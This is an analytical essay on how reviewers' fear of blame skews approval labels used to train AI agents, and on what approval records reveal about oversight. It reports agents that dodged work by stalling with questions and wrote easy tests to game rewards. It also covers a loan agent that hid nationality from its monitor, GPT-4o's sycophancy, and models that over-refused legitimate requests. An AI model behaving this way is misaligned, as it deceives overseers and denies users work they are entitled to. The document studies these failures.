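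Reviewers must also see the same information, because incentives can affect what people choose to find out. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers. A reviewer who fears blame for a wrongful approval might similarly avoid opening "old_results" so that they can plead ignorance. A separate experiment could measure this by letting reviewers choose what to look at.

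The table shows what the threshold formula predicts for each group, assuming the folder's stakes, a sensitivity of 2 and a one-in-ten chance that a proposal is harmful.

| Expected blame | Approval threshold | Harmful proposals rejected | Harmless proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 84% | 16% |
| 10 for wrongful approvals | 5% | 92% | 27% |
| 1 for wrongful rejections | 18% | 74% | 9% |
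| 10 for either mistake | 37% | 57% | 3% |

If decisions shifted in these directions and sensitivity stayed the same, fear of blame would be the best explanation. If reviewers rejected more harmful proposals and fewer harmless ones, that would mean blame had made them more attentive. No change would suggest that any existing bias toward approving or rejecting came from something else, or that the blame was too mild to affect their decisions.

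Researchers would need roughly 300 harmful proposals in each group, and so about 3,000 proposals per group in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 84% and 92%. They would need more if each reviewer made many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

None of the studies of AI agents discussed so far assigned blame in this way, so the evidence that such blame distorts approval of agents' actions is still indirect and comes mostly from other kinds of work. Almog's experiment with online workers varied only whether an evaluator could see the workers' reliance on AI, not which mistakes the workers were held responsible for.

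*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) came closer by varying the penalty for mistakes. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's opinion and could change their answers. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Haduong and Smith expected the penalty to help people use the AI's advice well, but its effects were mixed. For example, when the AI gave no explanation, participants facing the penalty were 6% worse at sticking to a correct answer when the AI disagreed, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

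The penalty was the same for mistaking a fake review for a genuine one as for the reverse, so the experiment could not show how unequal blame affects decisions. Losing 80 cents is also a poor substitute for a reprimand. An employer that also tests refused proposals could run a more realistic version by randomly choosing each month which kind of mistake each reviewer must explain to a manager.

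## What a model learns from defensive approvals

A developer who refuses to let an agent delete "old_results" may think the deletion is dangerous, or may fear being blamed if it goes wrong. The label is "rejected" either way. A model trained on such labels could learn to reproduce rejections that reviewers made out of fear of blame, along with those based on their judgment of the danger.

Companies can use approval labels to train an agent in two ways. They can train a reward model to predict whether a person would approve a proposal, then train the agent to make proposals that the reward model scores highly. Or they can reward the agent directly each time a person approves. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward actions more common and low-reward actions rarer.

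### Training on acceptances and rejections

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the next edit as a developer types. The developer accepts by pressing the Tab key, and Cursor rewards the model directly for accepted suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, a suggestion earns 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25 on average. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

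After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the training mostly removed suggestions that people did not want. But if users would accept a useful edit 30% of the time on its merits, and fear of blame reduced that to 20%, the model would stop suggesting it. This is unlikely with Tab, because few developers fear blame for accepting a line of code they can delete a second later.

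Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it also runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. This happened because of a flaw in the reward, not because users were fearful. However, reviewers who penalised bad actions and ignored missed opportunities could have the same effect.

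The labels can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for training on code suggestions. If the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the software records a rejection, even if the user was still reading.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method from Google DeepMind that relies much more heavily on approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its results over a whole task, so the agent can learn early steps that make it easier to cheat later. In one experiment, an agent had to write tests for a program and then write the program. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA instead rewards each step separately, based partly on an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, and ignores what happens afterwards. Agents trained with MONA wrote programs that did better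 on independent tests.

Under MONA, an agent's long-term planning has to come from the overseer's approval, so a defensive overseer could do more harm than under ordinary training. MONA also cannot prevent an agent from earning a high reward with a single undesirable action, such as proposing whatever is easiest to defend. Farquhar and colleagues recommended studying the method for future AI systems with superhuman abilities, not using it on the systems of early 2025.

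### From fear of blame to defensible proposals

The argument that defensive approvals distort a model has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval labels partly reflect the blame that reviewers expect.
2. Training treats the labels as verdicts on merit.
3. Expected blame depends on features of the proposal.
4. The model can detect those features.
5. The model therefore learns to propose what is easy to defend.

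Nobody has observed this whole sequence in one system, and the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

The evidence that labels reflect blame is indirect. Doctors, loan officers and judges all seem to respond to blame, but no experiment has varied which mistakes the reviewers of an AI agent are held accountable for. Blame may also be rare in the data that companies use. The coding sessions that Anthropic lists as possible training material come from consumer plans, and many of those users have nobody holding them accountable. Labels most plausibly reflect blame at companies that train agents on their own employees' approvals.

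The simplest training systems treat labels as judgments of merit by design, since an approval produces the same reward whatever the reviewer's reason for it. But companies usually combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety as well as for whether users like an answer. A reward for correctness could offset some of the effect of reviewers' fear, if the company gives it enough weight.

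There is good evidence that blame depends on what a person is asked to approve. In Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment, accountable people were most reluctant to accept risks from a drug that was not already on sale. Reviewers' caution can also change for reasons unrelated to the proposal. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that the less skilled bail judges in a large US city detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They attribute this to overreaction, though fear of blame could contribute. If reviewers become overcautious for only a week, a company that retrains its model every few hours could still teach the model that caution.

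Models can detect subtle features that affect their reward. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and the monitor did not detect this. An agent could probably also detect that a folder is on a production server or that a company rule covers the deletion, but it is less likely to detect that the reviewer's manager distrusts AI.

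The conclusion has the least direct support. Models do learn to please the people who rate them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more eager to agree with users and flatter them, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, though it had made several other changes at the same time. This case shows that a model can learn a bias from approvals, but not that one has learned a defensive bias, because users who enjoy flattery are not protecting themselves from blame.

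A model can be over-cautious for reasons other than defensive labels. When GitHub built a model to suggest code edits, it first trained the model on pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. The model was reluctant to touch unfinished code and often did nothing. GitHub blamed the data, which showed the finished code but not the steps developers took to reach it.

### Merit minus blame

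The approval threshold can be rewritten to show what a reward model would learn. Let u(x) be the merit of proposal x, meaning how much better it is on average to approve it than to reject it. Approving avoids the loss W if the proposal is harmless and causes the loss H if it is harmful:

u = (1 − p) × W − p × H

Let b(x) be the extra blame the reviewer expects from approving instead of rejecting. Approving risks the blame h for a wrongful approval but avoids the blame w for a wrongful rejection:

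b = p × h − (1 − p) × w

At the reviewer's threshold, u equals b. Real reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so suppose that the chance of approval rises smoothly with u − b and is 50% when the two are equal. Reward models commonly use this S-shaped curve:

Chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − b))

A reward model gives each proposal the score that best reproduces how often people approve it. That score is u − b, merit minus blame, and the labels don't show how much each contributes.

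For example, suppose "old_results" has a 4% chance of holding the only copy of the measurements, W is 1, H is 9, and the reviewer expects a blame of 10 for a wrongful approval and none for a wrongful rejection. The merit of deleting it is 0.60 and the expected blame is 0.40, so the score is 0.20. Reviewers approve 55% of the time, instead of 65% without blame. With 100 labels, the estimated score would typically be off by about 0.2. With a million, the estimate would be almost exactly 0.20, which is still 0.40 below the merit.

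*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a similar result for people who prefer answers that agree with the user. The reward model keeps their bias even with unlimited data. Checking whether labellers agree with one another may not reveal a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that stressful working conditions could push many labellers in the same direction, so that they agree with one another and are all wrong. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Fear of a shared manager would have the same statistical effect.

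If b is the same for every proposal, the reward model still ranks proposals correctly, but b distorts the choice between acting and doing nothing. If b is 0.40 and doing nothing has a reward of 0, an agent would stop making proposals with merit below 0.40, even though any proposal with merit above 0 is worth making. Asking people which of two proposals they prefer would remove a constant b, because it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. However, those comparisons can't show whether even the better proposal is worth making.

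Proportional blame changes neither the approval threshold nor the order of the proposals. If w and h are both k times the corresponding losses, the score is (1 + k) × u, which ranks the proposals in the same order as u does.

When b varies in other ways, the ranking can change. In this example, an agent can free up disk space in three ways, and nobody blames the reviewer for a wrongful rejection.

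| Proposal | Chance of harm | Merit (u) | Blame if harmful (h) | Expected blame (b) | Score (u − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder now | 4% | 0.60 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Delete it now, with a long justification that takes time to read | 4% | 0.50 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Install a script that deletes it next month | 6% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The scores rank the worse options above the better ones. The justification gives the reviewer no useful information, but it halves the blame because the reviewer can show it to a manager. The script is more dangerous because somebody may have added files to the folder by next month, but few people would connect the loss with an approval given weeks earlier. An agent trained on these scores would learn to prefer harm that is hard to trace.

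Some defensible proposals are also better. An agent that learns to make a backup before deleting anything reduces H as well as h, and fearful reviewers may teach this faster than relaxed ones. The damage comes from features of a proposal that reduce the reviewer's blame without reducing the harm.

Training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard method that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If an agent is at first equally likely to delete the folder with or without the long justification, and including it raises the score by 0.10, the trained agent will include it 73% of the time when β is 10 and 99% of the time when β is 50.

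Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. As the theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Researchers have therefore observed the amplification for sycophancy but have only derived it for blame.

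### What "rejected" means

Even a constant bias toward approving or rejecting changes what the labels mean. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, and the three equally sensitive reviewers from the signal detection example each decide on all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Proposals rejected | Share of rejections that were harmful | Harmless proposals rejected | Harmful proposals approved |
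|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-leaning | 371 | 25% | 278 | 7 |
| Neutral | 227 | 37% | 143 | 16 |
| Approval-leaning | 129 | 53% | 60 | 31 |

Most of the proposals that the approval-leaning reviewer rejects are harmful, but about three-quarters of those that the rejection-leaning reviewer rejects are harmless. If a company pools the labels, the model will treat all the rejections alike, and about half of them will come from the rejection-leaning reviewer.

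"Approved" has a much more consistent meaning across reviewers than "rejected". Between 96% and 99% of each reviewer's approvals were of harmless proposals. A company that doesn't know how its reviewers lean could therefore train an agent more safely on their approvals than on their rejections, though approvals alone would not teach the agent what to avoid.

With stakes of nine to one, the neutral reviewer makes the best decisions of the three, yet 63% of the proposals that reviewer rejects are harmless. A good reviewer's rejection means that the proposal was too risky given what the reviewer could see. A model that treats every rejected proposal as harmful will be wrong most of the time, even when blame plays no part in the decision.

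### Why wrongful rejections do not correct themselves

People correct wrongful approvals in the data once somebody notices the missing files. Wrongful rejections stay in the data as if they were right because of the selective labels problem, which here means that nobody sees what a rejected action would have done.

This problem appears in several fields. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes it for bail decisions. In medicine, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem, verification bias, back to 1983. Doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test, which can make a diagnostic method look better or worse than it is. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when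 an AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but it had no such records for loans that the AI would have approved and an officer had refused.

Correcting only the approvals leaves the data lopsided. Suppose the company finds all 16 harmful proposals that the neutral reviewer approved and marks them as bad. The data now contain 243 proposals labeled bad, although only 100 were harmful. For the rejection-leaning reviewer, the total is 378. A model trained on the corrected labels would learn to overestimate how often the agent's proposals are harmful, by a factor of about two to four.

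The next round of training can make this worse. Once an agent has learned that people reject deletions, it proposes fewer of them, so reviewers have fewer chances to approve one if they change their minds. If the agent stops proposing deletions altogether, it gets no new labels on them and could stay reluctant even after reviewers are no longer afraid to approve them.

Standard statistical corrections, which usually give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones, often fail here. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), exact answers are available if selection is random among cases with the same recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A reviewer who opens the folder before deciding may break the first condition, because the data do not record what they saw. A reviewer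 who refuses every deletion breaks the second. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual methods often fail even when the data record everything that influenced the decision.

Without these conditions, a company can calculate only a range. Suppose it wants to replace the rejection-leaning reviewer with a classifier that would approve 150 of the 371 rejected proposals. If all 150 are harmless, the company gains 150 units by approving them. If all are harmful, it loses 1,350. The range is 1,500 units wide, the number of disputed proposals multiplied by W + H. This is a simple case of a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

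### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

A company might instead use reviewers' decisions to infer what they really value, and train the agent on that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer this. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any behaviour.

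A reviewer who refuses to delete "old_results" may value the measurements in it and be choosing sensibly. But the reviewer might instead want the measurements gone and always choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and refuse out of habit. All three explanations predict the same decisions, so observing more decisions will never show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't identify what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "This person always does exactly what they want" is simpler than the truth because it needs no account of human biases. Applied to a defensive reviewer, it implies that avoiding blame is part of what the reviewer wants, so an agent that served those wants would help the reviewer avoid blame.

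The proof allows for any planner, but a company's question is much narrower. The company can assume that reviewers mostly want good outcomes, that they also fear blame, and that this fear should not count when training the agent. It could then infer b from how their decisions change when only the blame changes. But the company has to supply these assumptions itself. In particular, no record of what reviewers do can establish that their fear of blame should not count.

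### The over-cautious models of 2022–2024

AI companies have trained models that refused too much because of how people labelled their answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the company's earlier models often responded to sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) warns that labels from people without precise instructions can make a model overly cautious or judgmental.

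Both papers point to the labellers' instructions more than to fear of blame. *Constitutional AI* notes that an evasive answer is completely harmless, so people whose only task is to choose the less harmful answer will tend to favour evasion. Their instructions in effect set W to zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so labellers would produce the same data whether or not they feared blame. They may also have worried about letting a harmful answer through, but neither paper tested this.

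The remedies also dealt with instructions, and neither company had to make its labellers less afraid. Anthropic told people comparing answers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. It also trained a model using feedback from an AI that followed written principles, and that model was almost never evasive. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, had an AI grade answers against detailed rules, for example that a refusal should not be judgmental. Their model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

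Excessive refusal persists, but labellers now seem a less likely cause. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in an older test of excessive refusal, but 15.2% to 45.2% in a newer, harder one. In another test, most refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5 came from a separate classifier that blocked the prompt before the model could answer. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology research prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate requests.

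Differences that large suggest companies have chosen different policies. A company may itself be defensive, since it will be blamed if its model helps somebody make a weapon but will get little blame if a biologist has to look elsewhere. Changing how individual labellers work would not fix this kind of defensiveness.

### Getting better labels

The most direct remedy is to collect training labels separately from the live decision. An anonymous reviewer could judge the proposal later, knowing that their answer will not run a command or be seen by a manager. If their labels differ from the live reviewers' labels, fear of blame is one possible reason.

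Removing blame also removes other reasons to be careful. Anthropic's testers, who had none of their own files at stake, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A later labeller may also know less than the developer, who might remember what is in "old_results". A labelling company may check its workers against one another, so they would fear disagreeing with the majority instead of fearing a manager. The later labels are best used alongside the originals, at least until a company has tested which set is more accurate.

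Another approach is to estimate each reviewer's tendency to approve or reject and adjust for it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might have approved a case that another rejected. If an employer assigns proposals at random, the reviewers receive similar mixes of harmful and harmless ones, so differences in their results must come from the reviewers or from chance.

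Randomly assigning proposals to reviewers with and without immunity from blame can reveal hidden mistakes. Suppose an employer sends 1,000 proposals to each group. The immune group decides like the neutral reviewer and approves 757 harmless proposals, while the other group decides like the rejection-leaning one and approves 622. Both groups received about 900 harmless proposals, so the second group must have wrongly rejected about 135 more. It also approved 9.2 fewer harmful proposals on average, which reduced its losses by about 83 units. Overall, its losses were still about 52 units higher, and the employer can calculate this without running any rejected commands. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general result, which D'Amour describes as a comparison between human decisions with and without AI help.

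The comparison shows only how the groups differ, so it cannot detect a fear that they share. To find the total number of harmful proposals, an employer would have to estimate how many a reviewer who approved everything would let through. Angelova and colleagues made this kind of estimate for bail by extending the trend across judges who released different shares of defendants. With the three reviewers here, a straight line through the neutral and approval-leaning results predicts 51 harmful proposals, when there are actually 100. The estimate is too low because the proposals that even the most lenient reviewer rejects are much more dangerous than the rest.

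Relying on agreement between experts has the same weakness. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is sensible if the experts agree because the answer is obvious. But if ten reviewers all refuse deletions because they remember the same colleague's reprimand, the method would treat their shared fear as evidence that the deletions were wrong.

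Of these remedies, only running a random sample of rejected proposals in a sandbox provides direct evidence of what those proposals would have done. A sample of 200 of the rejection-leaning reviewer's 371 rejections would put the harmful share at 25%, give or take about 6 percentage points. That figure and the outcomes of the approved proposals are enough to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity and lean. The sample has to be random, because people who choose which rejections to test will probably choose the ones that look safest.

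One sample per reviewer would correct only a constant b. To find out whether blame also changes the ranking, an employer would need separate samples for different kinds of proposal, such as deletions with and without a written justification. A sandbox can show which files a command deletes, but not whether anybody needed them, so a person still has to judge the harm.

Rewarding the agent for what happens in the sandbox also carries a risk. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on simulated outcomes by letting a fixed copy of a model finish the task. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries, this time in a way that influenced the copy. An employer can reduce this risk by using the sandbox to measure the reviewers and correct for their lean, while basing the agent's reward on whether a proposal looked worthwhile before anyone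 ran it.

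## What approval records can show about oversight

A reviewer's click becomes both a training label and an entry in the oversight record. An auditor may read that record to learn whether anyone really supervised the agent, a regulator to check whether the company followed the law, and a court to try to work out who was careless after an accident. The company may also use it to decide how much freedom to give the agent. If reviewers approved 99% of last year's deletions, managers may let the agent delete files without asking, which is dangerous unless the reviewers looked at the requests.

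An approval record for deleting the folder "old_results" might contain the command, the agent's explanation, the developer's name, the time, the decision and a reason. The developer writes the reason knowing that somebody may read it if the folder turns out to have mattered. "I was fairly sure it was junk" is honest and useful to an auditor, but it would look terrible if the deletion had destroyed a month's measurements.

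### Writing for a later reader

A developer who fears blame for approving an agent's request to delete a folder could write "Approved under the storage policy", which shifts responsibility to whoever wrote the policy. They could escalate the request to a senior colleague so that another name appears beside the decision, even if the colleague knows less about the folder. Or they could paste the agent's explanation into the box for reasons. The record then seems to contain two opinions that the folder is disposable, although both came from the agent.

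Honest reviewers do all of these things too, because sometimes a policy settles the question or a colleague knows more. A single entry rarely shows that a reviewer is being defensive, but a pattern might, for example if someone cites the policy only when an approval could cause trouble.

Bail judges seem to choose their reasons in this way. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about the risk scores they receive before deciding whether to release a defendant, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one court. Most of those hearings opened with a statement that the judge's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". Judges cited the score when it was politically useful and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" it, adding a few perfunctory words about the case. One judge admitted using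 scores to justify decisions that a victim opposed.

Fewer than half of the judges who handled such hearings in the four courts took part, and they gave their reasons aloud instead of typing them into a log. Even so, a later reader of the transcripts could easily conclude that the scores guided nearly every decision, although the judges used them selectively.

A score on file can also make people reluctant to overrule it, as legal scholars feared would happen with judges. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who thought potential liability would make him unlikely to go against an AI's warning that a student was suicidal. In their experiments, judges who overruled an algorithm received little or no extra blame. People may therefore overestimate the risk, but fear of blame can still affect what they decide and write.

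### Why an approval rate proves little

An auditor who distrusts written reasons may prefer to count decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful proposals. The table adds a reviewer who approves everything and the neutral reviewer from the signal detection example. Losses are based on the folder's nine-to-one stakes.

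| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 97% | 29 | 29 | 291 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| Neutral, with a sensitivity of 2 | 82% | 5 | 154 | 197 |

The random reviewer does more damage than the one who approves everything, because the random rejections stop 29 harmless proposals and only one harmful one. Yet 30 rejections look more like oversight than none. The neutral reviewer does less damage than both but has the lowest approval rate of all. Nobody could rank these four reviewers by their approval rates alone, and the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users fits either of the first two.

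The rate becomes even less informative once reviewers know that it matters. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight and related official guidance. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that decisions are "solely automated", a category that European data protection law restricts. Some policies also require written reasons only from staff who overrule the algorithm. Staff subject to both rules would need a few disagreements on record but would have to justify each one in writing. The easiest way to do this is to overrule the algorithm in a few cases that nobody will dispute, which makes them more like the random reviewer.

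The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides. This can reveal faults in the AI, but a company that analyses only overrides will learn nothing about its careless approvals.

### Whom the law holds responsible

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in regulated products and systems used in education, asylum decisions or criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent doing ordinary software work is probably not in the high-risk category.

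The law requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under the duties listed on the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a harm is discovered after that period, the log may already have been deleted.

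According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. The EU AI Act specifies that logs must identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not explicitly require any system to record a reviewer's reasons or what was on their screen.

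These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Act penalises companies and public bodies, not the employee who reviewed the case. That should reduce the reviewer's fear of a fine, and an overworked reviewer can cite the duty to provide training and support. But employers will want evidence that they complied. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises that an organisational chart is not enough and recommends documenting the named reviewer, their authority, what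 triggers an intervention and where they can escalate a case. Recording who can stop the system also makes it easy to find someone to blame.

The Act may also push reviewers towards rejection. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. A reviewer who approves nearly everything might therefore face a charge of over-reliance, while one who rejects too much faces no equivalent charge. Enforcement would still be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue, proving automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. They also criticise the division of responsibility, since the provider has to make overseers aware of the bias but the deployer controls the conditions in which it appears.

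According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a customer could recover the cost of lost files from the developer, the reviewer's employer would have less reason to blame one of its staff. But the developer would want to show that a person had approved the deletion, so it could use the approval record in its defence. It might then add approval prompts for legal protection, whether or not reviewers can answer them well. Much would depend on whether a final law treated an approved action as unintended.

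Making developers liable might not reduce the blame on reviewers. When the judge in Ozer and colleagues' story followed an algorithm's mistaken advice, participants also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less.

### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work closest to an automated system often take the blame for failures they could barely control. Elish compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the technology's reputation.

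One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was losing coolant. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the tank they relied on instead stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but early news reports blamed "human error" and paid much less attention to the plant's design and management.

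The rules for testing a system can also put the blame on the human. Elish discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people after the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and anything that goes wrong after that counts as the pilot's failure. A company could similarly decide that an agent works correctly whenever it asks before acting, which would make every harmful action that followed an approval the reviewer's fault. In 2015, Tesla proposed something close to an approval prompt, in which drivers would "sign off" on automated lane changes by using the turn signal.

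Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer and its software, not the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking for the cause. The technicians also could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to absorb the blame just after a highly publicised accident. So it matters to a reviewer whether the record can quickly show what the prompt revealed, because an explanation that takes months to establish may come too late.

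These cases show that misplaced blame can happen, but not how often it does. Avery's handover experiments support Elish's argument. The Norwegian experiment on self-driving cars only partly supports it, because participants still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. Elish is also not arguing against automation, which has made flying much safer overall.

### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

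Green's objection to oversight policies goes further than Elish's concern about blame. First, Green argues, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies require. Overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green told the Financial Times (quoted in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, 2025). Second, requiring a human overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because the overseer makes them seem safe. When an algorithm fails, frontline staff can take the blame instead of the officials who bought it.

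Weak oversight is still better than none if nothing else changes. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of dangerous proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about four of the 30 in the earlier example. But if the company gives the agent more access because it has reviewers, and dangerous proposals rise by more than about 16%, more of them will get through than would have without any review. Whether weak oversight helps therefore depends largely on how companies and governments respond to having a reviewer, which is harder to measure than the reviewer's accuracy.

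Laux and Ruschemeier are more hopeful about improving oversight. They suggest that the AI Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for following the standards. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both for public approval before adopting the algorithm. These proposals are compatible, since either would require testing whether reviewers can catch mistakes, which cannot be determined from records of past approvals.

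### Checks that make a record informative

The most direct test is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. An employer could occasionally show reviewers a fake request and use software to block the command whatever they answer. On average, the random reviewer would refuse fewer than one of 20 dangerous fakes, while the perfect reviewer would refuse them all. Smaller differences require more cases to detect. An employer would need about 125 dangerous test cases per reviewer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who rejects 84% of harmful proposals from one who rejects 69%.

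Planted test cases could make blame more unequal. If they are all dangerous, the test can catch only wrongful approvals, and a reviewer can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The employer should therefore include harmless requests that look alarming and count wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. Frequent tests could also make reviewers more suspicious than the real proposals justify.

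Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that tests with planted mistakes can expose dangers that reviewers miss. But the results depend on which mistakes the employer plants. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment were far better at catching swapped digits than errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, a reviewer who spots every attempt to delete a home directory may still miss a build script that leaks a key.

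A second review uses real proposals, so the employer doesn't have to invent any. The second reviewer should see rejections as well as approvals, but should not know what the first reviewer decided or, to avoid outcome bias, what happened afterwards. Suppose the neutral reviewer rechecks all 1,000 decisions by the perfect reviewer and by the random one.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer agrees with approvals | Second reviewer agrees with rejections |
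|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84% | 84% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 82% | 18% |

The difference between the two reviewers is obvious from their rejections but would barely show in their approvals, because nearly all the proposals that either of them approved were harmless. With only 30 rejections in 1,000 decisions, an ordinary 10% sample would contain about three, so the employer should recheck a larger share of the rejections.

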